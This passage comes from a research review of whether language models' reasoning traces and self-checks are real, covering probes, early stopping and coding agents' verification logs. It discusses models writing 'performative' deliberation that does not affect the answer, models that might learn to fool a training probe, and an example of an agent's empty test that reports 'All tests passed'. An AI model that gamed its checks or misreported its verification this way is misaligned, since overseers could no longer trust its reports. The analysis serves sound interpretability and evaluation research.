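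The choice of traces matters too. The researchers kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Nearly all of these should end with the right answer, so even a perfect checker would have nothing to correct after the boundary.

The study also includes an experiment that doesn't depend on the definition alone. Using gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces, the researchers changed some of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction, much as Zhao and colleagues did to calculate the True-Thinking Score, and then forced an answer. In one condition they altered numbers before the boundary, and in the other they altered numbers after it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model kept its original answer:

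| Numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the conditions were unequal. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only damaged text to work from. When they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier text intact, so the model could ignore the damage and rely on a complete derivation. A fairer test would alter the earlier numbers and keep the later text, to see whether a recheck there could correct the answer.

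Even with the earlier text intact, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model still draws on what it writes after the boundary. In some of these runs, it may simply have copied an altered version of its answer, which it often restates near the end of a trace. The researchers warn against concluding that the later text is useless, and suggest that it might adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

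### Does rechecking reflect real doubt?

The two studies give different impressions of rechecking. Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking and reconsideration usually reflect genuine uncertainty. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, models often challenge or recheck an answer after it has settled, with little or no effect. Words such as "wait", "but" and "check" opened sentences about as often after the answer settled as before, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the answer is still open.

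But the two studies measured different things. Boppana and colleagues compared whole traces with one another and asked the monitor to mark only real changes of course. The other study compared two parts of the same trace and counted opening words, which include many routine uses of "but" and "let's". Both findings could hold if a model writes more doubt when a question is hard for it and spreads that doubt over the whole trace, including the part after its answer has settled.

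Frequent rechecking suggests that the model found the question difficult, but it doesn't show that any particular recheck could have changed the answer. Neither study planted an error in a settled answer to see whether later rechecking would catch it.

### Comparing the inner answer with the written one

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activations with their written reasoning at every step, for nine open models and seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from inside the network to get probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed when the probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.3, then searched the text so far for that answer.

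| Inner probability of the correct answer | Correct answer in the text so far | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | No | Aligned |
| High | No | Mismatch |
| High | Yes | Aligned |
| Low | Yes | Mismatch |

On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. The figure varied between tasks, from 4% for one model on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about paths through a network of made-up categories, to 92% for another model on a set of knowledge questions.

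The measure tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own answer. If a model has firmly settled on a wrong answer, it will usually have a low inner probability for the correct one and not mention it in the text, which counts as alignment. The measure therefore tends to miss the cases where a check would be most useful.

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0%, was what they call confabulated steps, in which the model has supposedly settled on its answer but keeps writing text that looks like deliberation. In 314 traces with such steps, they found that the answer never changed during those steps. They argue that a model that was really verifying its answer should have revised it at least occasionally.

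But the result follows partly from the definition of a confabulated step. A mismatched step counts as confabulated only if the inner probability changes by less than 0.02. If a check had led the model to a different answer, the probability would normally have changed by much more, and the step would have fallen into another category.

The definition also allows a step to qualify when the inner probability stays low, as long as the text has already mentioned the correct answer, perhaps in a list of options. In the 314 traces the probability was usually high, averaging 0.85. But in the full data, an estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the inner answer did not arrive at least two steps before the written one. This is hard to reconcile with the description of these steps as text written after an early decision, so the 58.0% shouldn't be read as the share of reasoning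 that was for show.

### Removing or replacing the confabulated steps

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model needed these steps by cutting traces at a confabulated step and making the model answer. It was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the same trace at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than when they cut it one or two steps away. But where a trace had several confabulated steps, they chose the one with the highest inner probability of the correct answer. Choosing that step should raise accuracy, whatever role the step itself plays.

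The benefit over a cut one or two steps away also depended on the task. It was about 8 points on two sets of short logic problems, but close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

Their second test is more convincing. They kept the trace complete but replaced one step with text of the same length from another trace. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. So the model could usually do without the confabulated steps. However, replacing them lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on one set of logic problems, and replacing even the random steps had little effect on average.

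In a small side experiment with 40 questions per task, the team added "Wait, let me verify each step..." after the original reasoning and let the model continue. Qwen 3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 10% to 62.5% on GPQA-Diamond, while Llama 3.1-8B's fell from 87.5% to 65% on a set of logic problems. Checking probably doesn't explain all of Qwen's gain. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of 10% suggests many original responses were unfinished or in the wrong format.

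### Why a decodable answer may not be a commitment

The models that Li and colleagues tested solved almost none of the ProsQA puzzles without reasoning, but more than 94% with it. Yet the logit lens often showed a high probability for the correct answer well before the text reached it. If the answer was already settled by then, it is odd that the models needed to write the reasoning. Perhaps the lens picks up a candidate named in the question, or perhaps the activations contain information that the models can't yet use.

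Dalton (2026) raises the general objection, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, that an answer researchers can decode from the activations may not be the one the model would give at that moment. Even if it is, the model may later change its answer, and the decoded information may not affect the final output.

Dalton tested three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on addition problems. For 77 problems with four-digit or six-digit numbers, Dalton cut the written reasoning after each step and asked for the answer. The models could often answer correctly before any reasoning, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable through much of the reasoning, and recovered near the end.

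Dalton counted an answer as committed only if it was correct at that point and at every later one. The answer was committed in at most 19% of runs halfway through the trace, and in at most 44% after 80% of it. These limits held regardless of which training stage the model writing or reading the reasoning came from. So an answer that was available at the start was usually not stable.

Accuracy may fall because the interruption itself can change the answer. If the text breaks off in the middle of adding the tens column, the model may give the partial result it has just written, even if it had already computed the right answer. Forced answering in general has this problem.

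Another of Dalton's experiments shows more directly that a model can lose a correct answer it could give without reasoning when the written reasoning contains a mistake. On ten problems, two versions of the model answered correctly without reasoning, but the earlier version's written reasoning led to a wrong answer. When Dalton gave each version that complete faulty reasoning, the earlier one repeated the wrong answer all ten times, while the fully trained one repeated it seven times and recovered the right answer three times.

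Among the other studies, the objection is strongest against Li and colleagues, who infer commitment from a probability inside the network. It is weaker against Boppana and colleagues' results on easy questions, where forcing the model to answer early also produced its final choice. It barely applies to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* as far as stability is concerned, because confidence stayed high after the boundary.

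Dalton's rule is also very strict. A single wrong answer resets the count, and Datta and colleagues found that brief flips are common, with about three per trace on maths and multiple-choice questions. They ignored changes that didn't last several steps, which would place the decision earlier. Dalton's rule also treats every run that ends in a wrong answer as uncommitted. And a 7-billion-parameter model doing column addition may behave quite differently from R1 recalling a historical term. Still, the results are a good reason to require more than an early probe reading before saying a model has settled on an answer.

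Dalton also warns that a passage can be unnecessary on its own and still be part of a useful process. Blocking the fully trained model's attention to the step that used a carried digit hurt its performance little more than blocking a random step. When Dalton also blocked the step before, which often stated the same carry, accuracy fell from 93% to 54%. Blocking a random pair of steps lowered it to 79%.

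### Stopping when the probe is confident

If the later text rarely matters, a developer could use a probe to end the reasoning early and save money. This also gives a rough measure of what that text contributes. Goodfire reports the following results for stopping as soon as the probe is 95% confident:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
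| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

These savings are impressive, especially on the easy questions. The slight gain for R1 on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about one of the 157 test questions. But a small loss of accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. If a model is right 90% of the time and keeps 96.7% of that accuracy, its accuracy falls to 87% and its errors rise from 10% to 13%. In that case, the skipped text had been preventing almost a quarter of the errors the model would otherwise make. Missing checks may not explain all of the loss, because the probe also supplies the answer and may misread it.

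*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* used a different kind of probe, which estimates whether the current answer is final, and then had the model give the answer itself. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first positive reading saved 39% of the tokens but kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five positive readings in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, the method saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

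Stopping at the boundary should cause almost no loss, so these losses come mainly from stopping too soon. On tasks the probe was not trained on, it stopped before the boundary in up to about a fifth of traces. A user who sees only that an answer looks settled has the same problem, because a confident temporary guess can look like a final answer until the model has written more.

Datta and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-4B. Their simple stopping rules, some based on probes, reduced reasoning by about 500 tokens per question, with a 2% drop in accuracy.

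Early stopping can cut off a correction, as one of R1's traces shows. The question was what the line `print tuple[0]` does in Python 3. R1's reasoning first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90% after R1 had considered each option. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed to another option. A rule that stopped at 90% confidence would have ended the trace before this correction.

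Goodfire notes that if accuracy is all that counts, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident. A well-calibrated reading of 95% means the model will end up with a different answer about one time in twenty. Further reasoning usually won't change the answer, but the few cases where it does may include the errors that a check is meant to catch.

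## Internal signals of correctness, and training models to check

A check can only catch a mistake if something in the model's computation differs between right and wrong answers. Probes for settled answers predict which answer the model will give, right or wrong, so they can't show whether such a difference exists. Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether the answer is correct.

### Probes for correctness

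Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, collected traces from QwQ-32B and five R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each trace into chunks, starting a new one at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and compared it with the known solution. If a chunk had no answer, the team merged it with the nearest one that did. Their probe used the model's last-layer activations at the end of a chunk to estimate the probability that the chunk's answer was right.

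For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.80 on AIME problems and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Its probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, so answers it gave an 80% chance of being correct were right roughly 80% of the time. But the probes didn't always work on datasets they weren't trained on. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K, barely better than guessing.

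The probe's published accuracy, precision and recall give an estimate of how well it would work as a check. On MATH, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B flagged 12% of right answers and roughly 60% of wrong ones as wrong. If 70% of all answers were right, about 84% of the unflagged ones would be right. On AIME, where this model got far fewer answers right, only 37% of the unflagged answers were right.

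R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote nearly seven chunks per MATH problem, and about three quarters of its intermediate answers were right, so it often kept writing after a correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it at the first answer that the probe gave at least a 90% chance of being correct, it used 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With a threshold of 85%, it used 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't fully use that information.

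The results show that some of the extra text was unnecessary, and that the activations contained enough information to detect when it was. But the probe was trained on thousands of answers that Gemini had marked using the known solutions. The experiment doesn't show that the model could use the same information without that help.

### Correctness or difficulty

The probe may also be detecting something other than a mistake, such as how hard the question is. Activations that reflect only difficulty would still predict correctness fairly well over a mix of easy and hard questions.

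In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a model without reasoning training. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether a complete trace had reached the right answer. After only the first step, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. The researchers describe this as the model detecting and concealing its errors, but a signal that appears before the model has made an error seems more like a prediction that the question will be hard.

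They also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. In the 3B model, wrong attempts still got higher error scores, but the difference was much smaller. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For the one reasoning model they tested, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 across questions but showed no detectable difference between right and wrong attempts at the same question. Only 14 questions had both kinds of attempt, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Zhang and colleagues also pooled answers to different questions, so difficulty may explain part of their results too.

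Tests on two more recent models raise further doubts. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in thinking mode. The probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model verified or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The activations added some information, but less than the 0.05 that the team had set in advance as a meaningful margin.

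The researchers also sorted the wrong traces by what had gone wrong. They let the model continue several times from many points in each trace to see where it could still reach the right answer. In some traces, the model had a realistic chance until one step and almost none afterwards, so a check at the right moment could have saved the answer. For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of these traces, giving them at least an even chance of being right. It also missed 47% of the wrong traces from which the model could have recovered at any point.

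No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that picked a late step based on the trace's length. So a probe can be reasonably good at identifying answers that are probably wrong but little help in finding the error.

### Trying to use the signal

If a model's activations contain a signal of correctness, researchers might be able to strengthen it and get better answers. Yuan and colleagues tried this in several ways with little success, and they call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". Steering Qwen2.5-3B and 7B away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. When they used a probe of the signal to choose the best of 12 attempts, the 3B model reached 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Asking the models to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points, and even a perfect signal of when to retry would have added only 1 point.

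Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched more thoroughly in a model of only 3 million parameters. They trained it on a version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. Near the end of a trace, their probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. But steering never improved results consistently. In one of the best cases, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct answers wrong.

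Nwadike and colleagues also criticise Zhang and colleagues for using only the last layer, where the model has almost finished computing its next token and can no longer act on the signal at that position. The stopping test also had a limit of 10,000 tokens. When Nwadike and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 57% of its traces exceeded that limit. (This matters less for the published result, which was on the easier MATH problems.)

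These failures are weaker evidence against internal checking than they seem. If a model uses a signal of correctness to decide whether to stop or keep looking, pushing that signal towards "correct" would make the model accept whatever answer it had, including a wrong one. This would not improve the answer, and it might prevent a useful check. An example comes from a much larger model, with about 3 billion parameters, trained on the same kind of puzzle.

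### A check traced to three attention heads

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's method, rewarding the model for correct answers and for using the required format. The model learned to write one attempt per line, each with a verdict. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it rejects several combinations with "(not 28)", then writes that 40 × 14 / 20 is 28 and adds "(this works)".

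This regular format let the researchers examine the activations just before each verdict. Attention heads are the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens, and the researchers looked for heads that focused on the target number when the model had found a solution. Of 576 heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to that number. In later layers, the researchers found components that promoted words such as "success" or the Chinese for "failed".

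They then took 300 cases in which the model had found and accepted a correct solution, and switched off some of these parts before each verdict. Switching off the 33 heads, or just three of them in the same layer, almost always made the model reject its correct solution, write "not" and carry on searching. The activity of the "success" components also fell sharply, which suggests that the heads compare the result with the target and pass the outcome to those components. Switching off the "success" components alone made the model less sure but didn't usually change its verdict.

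Removing part of a network can disrupt it in many ways. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that disabling a head does not by itself establish that it has a specific role. Lee and colleagues also tested random sets of three and 33 heads, which helps rule out general damage as the explanation. They found other small sets of heads whose removal disabled the check, so the three heads are not the only parts involved.

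This is stronger evidence of a real check than the words "this works", which a model could write out of habit. The researchers changed only the model's ability to compare its result with the target, not the attempt itself, and the verdict changed. The verdict also affected what the model did next, since it kept searching instead of giving its answer. The false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100%. If the damaged model still rejected wrong attempts, its detection rate was just as high, and its verdicts no longer distinguished right attempts from wrong ones.

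In a few examples, the researchers instead added the probe's "solution found" direction to the activations. When the target was 46, the model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" We would expect this if the model uses the signal, and it shows why strengthening the signal doesn't improve answers.

The check is real but narrow, and it could not catch a mistake in the same example. Before any steering, the model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is exactly 46, but miscalculated it as 113 and rejected it. The check correctly compared 113 with 46, but it did not test the arithmetic. A 2025 circuit study summarised in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found something similar in other small models. Those models detected arithmetic errors using attention heads that match surface digits, before the higher layers had finished the calculation.

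Most prompts don't include the correct answer for the model to compare with its own. A model asked to find the area of a triangle, for example, can't look up the right number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suspect that checks based on general knowledge use similar signals, but they didn't test this.

Even on Countdown, checking was harder to disable in a general model. The team gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B five worked examples in the same format and switched off 351 of its 1,920 heads. The model usually rejected the correct solution at first, but then corrected itself with a sentence such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It seems to have had other ways to make the comparison, and in these cases the text after "Wait" did correct a wrong verdict.

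### Rewarding the model for judging answers

Lee and colleagues' model learned to check even though the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. A model can hardly succeed at Countdown without comparing its result with the target, but on ordinary maths problems it can earn the reward by making fewer mistakes in the first place.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore rewarded checking directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps. At each step, the model attempted a batch of maths problems and software marked the answers. The team discarded problems on which every attempt had failed, and selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the rest. They then showed the model a problem with one of its own answers, and rewarded it only for correctly judging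 whether that answer was right, not for solving problems.

It is important to have equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers were right, a model could earn 90% of the reward by approving every answer without really checking any.

For comparison, the team trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for solving problems. The table shows average accuracy and response length on six sets of maths problems. The last column shows how often each model correctly judged solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

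| Model | Rewarded for | Accuracy | Tokens | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, while writing much less. One possible reason is that the judging models seem to have been given each answer without the reasoning behind it. To judge such an answer, a model often has to work out the problem itself, so learning to judge also gives it practice in solving.

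The researchers' main claim is that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at checking. The two smaller models fit this, since the 1.5B model's judgements barely improved with ordinary training and the 3B model's got worse. But the 7B model improved from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as with training on judgement. So the claim may not hold for larger models, at least when they judge another model's work. (In *Guided Verifier* (2026), which deals with questions that include images, a model that had become better at reasoning was again not significantly better at verifying.)

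### Recovering from planted errors

A model that can judge a finished answer might still overlook errors while solving a problem. To test this, Chen and colleagues took reasoning by Qwen2.5-7B on 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the first few steps to include mistakes. The models had to continue from there, with no hint that anything was wrong. The model trained to judge answers reached the right answer substantially more often than the one trained to solve problems, which was only slightly better than the original model.

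This comes close to measuring whether checks work, because every case contained an error to find. The score still depends only on the final answer, so a model could also succeed by starting again without noticing the mistake. The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy on ordinary problems, so a general difference in ability probably doesn't explain the result. The models might not do as well with their own mistakes, which may be harder to recognise than ones GPT-4.1 has written.

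The researchers attribute the shorter responses to better-timed checks that replace repeated empty ones. They may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the responses are shorter because the reward for judgement does not directly train the model's solutions. Ordinary training does, and it can make them longer, as it did for R1-Zero.

The shorter responses also came with lower accuracy in some cases. On AIME 2025, the 7B model scored 11.7% after training on judgement and 18.1% after training on solving, though the order was reversed on AIME 2024. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 1.5B and 7B models their best average scores, 22.7% and 40.3%.

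### Filtering out traces that continue too long

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tried to remove unnecessary text without rewarding short responses. They used forced answering on traces from two R1-Distill models to find the first step after which the model could give the correct answer. They labelled everything after that step as "theater" and trained a probe to recognise it from the models' activations.

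They then trained the models with GRPO, eight attempts per question. A fixed copy of the original model processed each attempt, and the probe scored the resulting activations. If the average score was too high, the attempt earned no reward and had no direct influence on the update, even if its answer was right. The table compares this with ordinary GRPO:

| Task | Accuracy | Characters of reasoning | Flagged by the probe |
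| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 77.8% → 83.0% | 2,351 → 1,895 | 0.6% → 0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.4% → 18.3% | 12,382 → 11,875 | 26.7% → 7.6% |
| Tool use | 52.9% → 55.9% | 1,248 → 1,018 | 52.7% → 46.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | 62.4% → 62.4% | 4,973 → 5,240 | 1.6% → 0.8% |

Parekh and Goyal say that their method preserves or improves accuracy, but for LiveCodeBench this depends on the measure. Their main comparison uses the highest score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. The final models, shown in the table, solved 28 of the 131 problems with ordinary GRPO and 24 with the filter. The researchers report both results and acknowledge the conflict. With one training run per condition, a difference of four problems could easily be chance.

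The gain on GSM8K is unlikely to come from less theater. The probe flagged only three of the 500 ordinary traces (0.6%), and none after filtering. Removing three long endings can't shorten the average trace by 19% or raise accuracy by 5 points. The filter may have changed the training in some other way, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

LiveCodeBench is a better test, because the probe flagged far more traces there. A penalty on length made those traces slightly shorter than the filter did, but the share the probe flagged rose to 37.4%. So shortening a trace doesn't necessarily remove the text that comes after the answer is available.

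### The probe as judge of its own training

Parekh and Goyal warn that their main measure is partly circular because they use the same probe to select the training attempts and then to measure the result. A model could therefore learn to write text that gets a low score from the probe but contains just as much padding.

The researchers tested whether the models had merely learned to fool the probe by using judges that never saw its scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of the ordinary LiveCodeBench traces as free of theater, compared with 73% of the filtered ones. A second judge compared traces in pairs, so 50% would mean no difference. It found the ordinary trace more padded in 71% of pairs on GSM8K and 72% on tool use, but only 57% on LiveCodeBench. New forced-answering tests on LiveCodeBench were also consistent with the probe's scores. These results make it unlikely that the models had only learned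 to fool the probe, but the researchers call for larger human audits.

Reasoning with less padding isn't necessarily better checked. The labels count every step after the first correct answer as theater, including a sound check that confirms it. Parekh and Goyal point out that corrections made before that step don't count as theater. But the model has no answer key when it reaches an answer, so if it learns to stop there, it may also stop after wrong answers that another check would have caught. They didn't plant errors to test whether this happens.

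Chen and colleagues' planted-error test is therefore better evidence about checking. Their models recovered from errors more often than models trained to solve problems, and wrote less, so better checking doesn't require longer traces, at least in small models on maths problems. Parekh and Goyal's models wrote less on three of the four tasks, but may have checked more, less or as much as before.

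## Checks that can be run: coding agents and executable reasoning

Researchers have to alter the text of a maths trace or look inside the network to learn whether a check in the trace could have caught an error. Coding agents are easier to study. A coding agent is a language model that works through a computer terminal. It writes a command, software runs it, and the output goes back into the model's input. When the agent tests its work, the software records the test and its output in a log that the model doesn't write.

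In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) used such logs to measure how often agents' checks are right. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, a set of practical terminal tasks with official tests that the agent can't see.

Three language models acted as judges. One of them, GLM-5.2, was also among the ten models tested. The judges read each log without seeing the official result and located the command after which the agent first had a complete solution it could have handed in. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was already right when the agent began to check it.

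The three judges also classified the first round of checks, up to the first change that the agent made in response. The outcome could be an error, no error or nothing usable. On 20 logs that people had reviewed by hand, each judge's labels were right 77% to 87% of the time. The team used majority votes, which should be more reliable, but the results could still be off by a few percentage points. These are the averages over the ten models:

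| Measure | Definition | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt rate | Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.53% |
| Usable outcomes | Attempted checks that gave a clear result | 99.36% |
| Error detection | Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% |
| Error-signal precision | Error signals for which the solution really was wrong | 92.65% |
| Correct passes | Right solutions that passed the checks | 90.25% |
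| Pass reliability | Passes for which the solution really was right | 51.52% |
| Repair success | Correctly detected errors that the agent went on to fix | 49.36% |

### Why an attempted check is almost no evidence

The agents checked all but about one in 200 complete solutions, whether the solutions were right or wrong. Learning that a solution was checked therefore changes the estimated chance that it was right by less than half a percentage point.

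The habit seems to come from the models themselves, because the software that connected them to the terminal did not tell them to test their work. But the standard for a check was low. Listing a directory to confirm that a file existed was enough, although a check had to be more than a statement that the solution looked correct.

### What the checks caught

The result of a check is much more informative than the fact that the model attempted one. These checks flagged 61% of wrong solutions and at most about 10% of correct ones, so on average they worked, but they still missed many wrong solutions.

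A passed check considerably raised the chance that a first solution was right, from 32% to about 50%, though Luo and colleagues call it weak evidence because only about half of the passing solutions were right. Error signals were highly precise partly because so many first solutions were wrong. If 90% of first solutions had been right, and right and wrong solutions had each passed at the same rates as before, about 95% of passes would have been correct, but only about 40% of error signals would have been.

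The averages hide large differences between models. Here are six of the ten:

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Passes that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
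| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |

The strongest models detected a smaller share of their errors than the weakest one, but they didn't necessarily test less carefully. A weak model probably makes many mistakes that show up as soon as the program runs, while the mistakes left in GPT-5.5's solutions are likely to be subtler. A pass from Qwen3.5-9B's checks is stronger evidence than one from GPT-5.5's, because it multiplies the odds that the solution is right by about 3, compared with 1.8. Even so, a Qwen3.5-9B solution that passes is probably wrong, because so few of the model's solutions were right in the first place.

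The detection rate covers only the first round of checks, and it counts an error as exposed if the output contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked the contradiction. The agents may therefore have noticed fewer errors in that round than the rate suggests, but they could also find more later. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points between its first complete solution and its final one. Only about 19 of those points came from repairing errors exposed in the first round. Most of the other ten must have come from fixing solutions whose errors the first round did not expose.

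Agents repaired about half of the errors they had correctly detected, a much higher rate than models had for correcting wrong first answers to AIME problems. Across the ten models, repair success and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. I would expect some of that correlation, because a model that can fix a faulty program can usually write a good one, and every repair also adds to final accuracy.

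### What a command log shows

One of the logs comes from GLM-5.2, which had to complete a proof that $n+m=m+n$ in Coq, a programming language for proofs. When the agent compiled its first complete version, the compiler reported an error at line 13 and produced no output file. The agent then worked out that it had used an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrote that step and compiled again. The new version compiled successfully and passed the official tests.

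A reader of this log doesn't have to trust the model's description of its work, because the log contains the command, the error message, the edit and the second result. It also shows that the check could fail, since it failed the first time. In a maths trace, by contrast, the model writes both the check and its result.

A log can also expose an empty check. Suppose an agent has to write a function that finds the median of a list, and tests it like this:

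```python
expected = median([3, 1, 2, 10])
assert median([3, 1, 2, 10]) == expected
print("All tests passed")
```

The second line is supposed to stop the program if the two values differ. But both values come from the function under test, so the test passes whenever the function gives the same result twice. The correct median is 2.5, but a function that returned the largest number, 10, would also pass. That function would have failed if the agent had written 2.5 as the expected value.

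In the study, this test would count as an attempted check, and probably as a passed one. A final message of "all tests passed" would also be true. But the test could hardly have failed, and only someone who read it would find that out.

For one of their experiments, Luo and colleagues wrote detailed instructions on what counts as good evidence. The agent should take the expected result from somewhere other than the program being tested, and decide in advance what would distinguish a pass from a failure. It should test the actual finished program, after the last relevant change, and let the test run to completion. The instructions treat a successful compilation or an existing file as supporting evidence only, to be used when the agent can't test the required behaviour more directly. (In the Coq task, compilation was a strong test, because the compiler checks every step of the proof.)

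Even a complete log doesn't show whether the agent took the output into account, although the agent's next command often gives a good indication. A well-designed test can also miss a requirement that the agent misunderstood, just as repeating a calculation doesn't reveal a misread question.

### Teaching agents to check their own mistakes

Researchers used these instructions to try to improve how three Qwen3.5 models check their work. Each model worked on a task until it had a complete solution. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, then received the instructions and took over. It tested the solution, repaired it if necessary and tested it again. The researchers kept the successful attempts, removed the instructions from them, and trained the smaller Qwen models to imitate only GLM-5.2's part.

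For comparison, they trained the same models on attempts that GLM-5.2 made from start to finish. Those attempts also include checks, but GLM-5.2 was checking its own solutions, which may contain different mistakes. The table shows accuracy on TerminalBench and the average number of tokens the model wrote per task. The token counts cover only tasks that all three versions of a model solved at least once.

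| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6% | 14,900 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Complete attempts | 27.7% | 54,200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Checks and repairs | 36.3% | 61,010 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4% | 16,240 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Complete attempts | 55.1% | 35,860 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Checks and repairs | 63.3% | 42,150 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2% | 12,030 |
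| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Complete attempts | 45.3% | 48,830 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Checks and repairs | 49.8% | 48,370 |

Both kinds of training made the models write two to four times as much, but training on checks and repairs raised accuracy more in every case. The two trained versions of the 35B model wrote almost exactly the same amount but differed in accuracy by 4.5 points. For the 9B model, training on complete attempts more than tripled the amount of text but raised accuracy by only about 1 point. A user could not have told from the token counts alone which version was better.

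Better checks don't account for the whole improvement. On average, training on checks and repairs made first solutions 5.5 points more accurate and increased the gain after the first solution by 7.2 points. The 7.2-point increase could come from finding errors better, fixing them better, or both.

### Claims of checks that never ran

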